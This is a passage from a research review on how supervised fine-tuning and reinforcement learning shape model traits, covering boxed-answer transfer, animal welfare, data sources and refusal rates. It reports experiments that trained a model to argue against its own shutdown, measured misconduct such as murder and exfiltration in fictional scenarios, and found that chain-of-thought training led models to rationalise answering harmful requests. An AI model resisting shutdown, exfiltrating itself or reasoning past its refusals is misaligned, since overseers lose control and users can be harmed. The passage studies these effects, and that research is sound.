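De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the value of stated reasons on much smaller models. In the simplest experiment, they wanted Qwen3-4B to put every final answer in a box. They trained it on 150 mathematical problems with boxed answers, then asked it questions on other topics, such as gifts and technical problems. In some versions of the training data, every response began with a fixed sentence. The table shows how often the model boxed its answers to the non-mathematical questions.

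| Training responses | Boxed answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Examples only | 10.3 |
| Opening sentence states the boxing rule | 94.5 |
| Same, but the boxed answer is not in the loss | 97.4 |
| Opening sentence calls this one question from a larger set | 62.5 |
| Opening sentence promises full effort | 44.5 |
| Other neutral opening sentences | 21.5–24.7 |

The examples alone fit two rules equally well, "box every answer" and "box mathematical answers", and the model mostly followed the second. Stating the rule removed the ambiguity. The model probably also generated the rule in its responses and then followed it as an instruction, because inserting the sentence at the start of a response made the model more likely to box its answer without any training. Transfer was just as good when the rule appeared at different points in the response, although that test used a newer model and more examples.

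The neutral sentences complicate this explanation, because the best of them produced more than half of the transfer despite containing no information about boxes. De la Fuente and Conmy have no firm explanation, though they note that a sentence about a set of problems may encourage the model to treat any prompt as an exercise. Alternatively, a fixed opening may make the new response resemble the training responses, so that the model continues in the same way. The stated rule is also barely a reason, since it describes what the model does but not why.

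### Concern for animals and self-preservation

Two further experiments used fuller reasons. GPT-4.1 answered everyday questions that involved animals, then rewrote its answers to make the concern for animal suffering more explicit. For a control version, it kept the recommendations but replaced the moral reasons with practical ones. For example, every version of the answer to a question about a harmless spider recommended moving it outdoors, but the reason in the control was to avoid a mess. Qwen3.5-4B showed more concern for animals in new situations after training on either version with moral reasons than after training on the control. The model didn't bring animals into programming questions.

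This result is less informative than it looks because the judge scored how much concern each response expressed, and such concern was deliberately left out of the control data. A model could therefore recommend the same treatment of animals and still get a low score. A better test of behaviour would score only the recommendation.

The other experiment taught an undesirable trait, which researchers sometimes do to study how such traits arise. The model learned to argue against its shutdown on the grounds that users would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. The version with the most explicit personal reasons produced the strongest self-preservation in 36 new interactive scenarios. The control kept many of the practical arguments for continued operation, so the experiment compares kinds of reasons rather than their presence or absence. It also shows that stated reasons can spread bad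 behaviour as well as good behaviour.

### The cost of another model's reasons

Training on reasons written by another model can damage abilities unrelated to the trait being taught. De la Fuente and Conmy had different models rewrite the same first answers from GPT-4.1. Before training, the student model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored about 73–74% on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test. Training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 lowered its score to 57–60%, while training on its own rewrites lowered it to 67–69%. Rewrites by a larger Qwen model did about as little damage as the student's own, and sources did more damage the less likely their text was under the student model. However, the student's own rewrites taught the traits less strongly, and the difference between sources was unclear on a general knowledge test and in mathematics.

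The same trade-off appeared in a larger model. Other researchers had trained Qwen3-32B on about 10,000 responses by Claude Opus that applied a philosophy of impermanence, to make the model less self-interested. De la Fuente and Conmy repeated this training and tried several changes to it. They measured misconduct as its average rate in fictional scenarios about murder and exfiltration (unauthorised copying).

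| Training of Qwen3-32B | GPQA-Diamond (%) | Misconduct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 40–46 |
| Claude's responses | 48.0 | 2–3 |
| Qwen's own responses on the same philosophy | 60.6 | 12.1 |
| Claude's responses mixed with Qwen's ordinary answers | 68.7 | 4.0 |
| Claude's responses, then Qwen's ordinary answers | 71.2 | 41.0 |

Part of the lost accuracy came from responses that never reached a final answer, but the model also did worse on questions it finished. Mixing in Qwen's answers to general prompts, which made up about 23% of the examples, prevented most of the loss and kept misconduct low. Claude Sonnet's answers to the same prompts didn't restore accuracy, so the benefit came from which model wrote the answers rather than from the extra training.

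The order of training mattered just as much. Training on Qwen's ordinary answers afterwards restored its accuracy but removed the safe behaviour. These figures come from separate runs, so small differences between rows mean little, but the rise from 4% to 41% is too large to dismiss. Safe behaviour learned from demonstrations, even ones full of reasons, can disappear during harmless later training. Earlier training on documents about the philosophy slowed the loss. At the worst point of another run, a model trained without the documents had lost 88% of its improvement, compared with 39% for a model trained with them.

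### Weaker refusals after training on mathematics

Training on reference solutions can also change how safely a model behaves, even when the solutions contain no examples of safe or unsafe behaviour. Ren and colleagues found that training on long chains of thought improved their models in science and programming but also made them more willing to answer harmful requests. They trained three base models on the same mathematical solutions, with or without the long chains of thought. They then gave each model 300 harmful requests and counted the responses that received the highest harmfulness score from a judge model.

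For Qwen3-14B-Base, they also used a list of phrases to detect "self-rationalisation", where the model's reasoning contains an objection followed by a justification for answering, such as education.

| Training of Qwen3-14B-Base | Harmful responses (%) | Self-rationalisation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| Solutions without the CoT | 23.3 | 31.0 |
| Solutions with the CoT | 53.7 | 67.3 |

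The other two models showed the same contrast. Before training, the models often refused briefly. Afterwards, they tended to start with warnings, reason their way to complying, and provide the harmful content with caveats.

Ren and colleagues suggest that this may be a form of generalisation. In a long mathematical solution, a model meets an obstacle, tries another approach and keeps going until it has an answer. If the model being trained learns this as a general habit, it may treat its own tendency to refuse harmful requests as another obstacle. On this view, the persistence that helps it with new science questions also weakens its refusals.

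Some of the evidence fits this explanation. The model trained without the CoT scored higher for the quality of its answers to ordinary requests, so greater general helpfulness doesn't explain why the model trained with the CoT was more harmful. Across checkpoints of the run with the CoT, the rates of harmful responses and self-rationalisation had a correlation of 0.98. But that doesn't establish a cause, and longer reasoning gives a phrase detector more text to match. Training without the CoT also made self-rationalisation five times as common but hardly increased harmful responses. The two datasets differed in length, so greater drift from the base model may have contributed to the harm.

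Long reasoning can make a model less safe even without further training. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without a thinking stage. On adversarial questions about deception, its safety score was 0.90 with thinking off and 0.71 with it on. Ren and colleagues' models had received no instruction or safety training, so their experiment doesn't show how well deliberately trained refusals would survive.

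### Rewarding beneficial traits

RL can also make good behaviour carry over from one subject to another. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote conversations for OpenAI that tested fifteen traits, including honesty, fairness and openness to correction. Each conversation had criteria for a good response, which determined the reward. The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual RL data with these conversations, and gave a comparison model the same amount of RL on the usual data alone.

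The trait model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations of safety and benefit, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant. In a stricter test, all the new conversations were about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On one that measured resistance to cheating on impossible programming tasks, its score rose from 13.6% to 40.0%.

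The conversations alone didn't produce these gains. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, compared with seven under the trait reward. Similarly, in Anthropic's SFT experiments, the standard that responses had to meet mattered more than the choice of scenario.

The trait model's refusal rate also rose, from 13.2% to 23.9% on the safety evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. This doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the comparison included only prompts that both models answered.

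Later SFT on bad medical advice harmed the trait model's general behaviour much less than a comparison model's. On one measure of misalignment, the trait model's score fell by 0.08 and the comparison model's by 0.36. However, the comparison model had received no RL, so any large amount of RL might have given the same protection.

### SFT and RL on the same safety data

None of these experiments measures how SFT and RL on equal data compare in their effects on safe behaviour. Jagadeesh and colleagues had no SFT version of their trait training. Kutasov and colleagues say that RL on the same prompts had similar effects, but give no figures. Ren and colleagues ran RL on their mathematical problems, but compared it with SFT only on reasoning and general abilities. The success of trait training is therefore no evidence that SFT on the same conversations would have failed. Ren and colleagues' result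 also does not show that weaker refusals are specific to SFT, since RL can also reward long and persistent reasoning.

Some evidence suggests that SFT strongly affects how models behave. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* attributes most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to pretraining and SFT rather than RL, though it doesn't extend this conclusion to other model families.

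Jia and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison of SFT and RL, because they used the same safety dataset, STAR-1, for both. DeepSeek-R1 generated the dataset's reference responses. SFT on them raised the safety score of a model already distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by 0.39, but that of IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny by only 0.02. Granite started with a higher score than the distilled model but finished with a lower one. The responses were also less likely under Granite, so its smaller gain fits the evidence on unfamiliar text. In an initial test on the distilled model, both methods improved safety. SFT left its accuracy on competition mathematics about the same, while RL raised it slightly. Jia and colleagues report that RL's safety gains were also stronger and more consistent across model families.

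SFT and RL used the same dataset but received different training information. SFT imitated DeepSeek-R1's responses, while RL used the model's own responses, a safety reward and a penalty for moving away from the original model. Any of these differences could therefore explain RL's advantage, as in the comparisons on mathematics.
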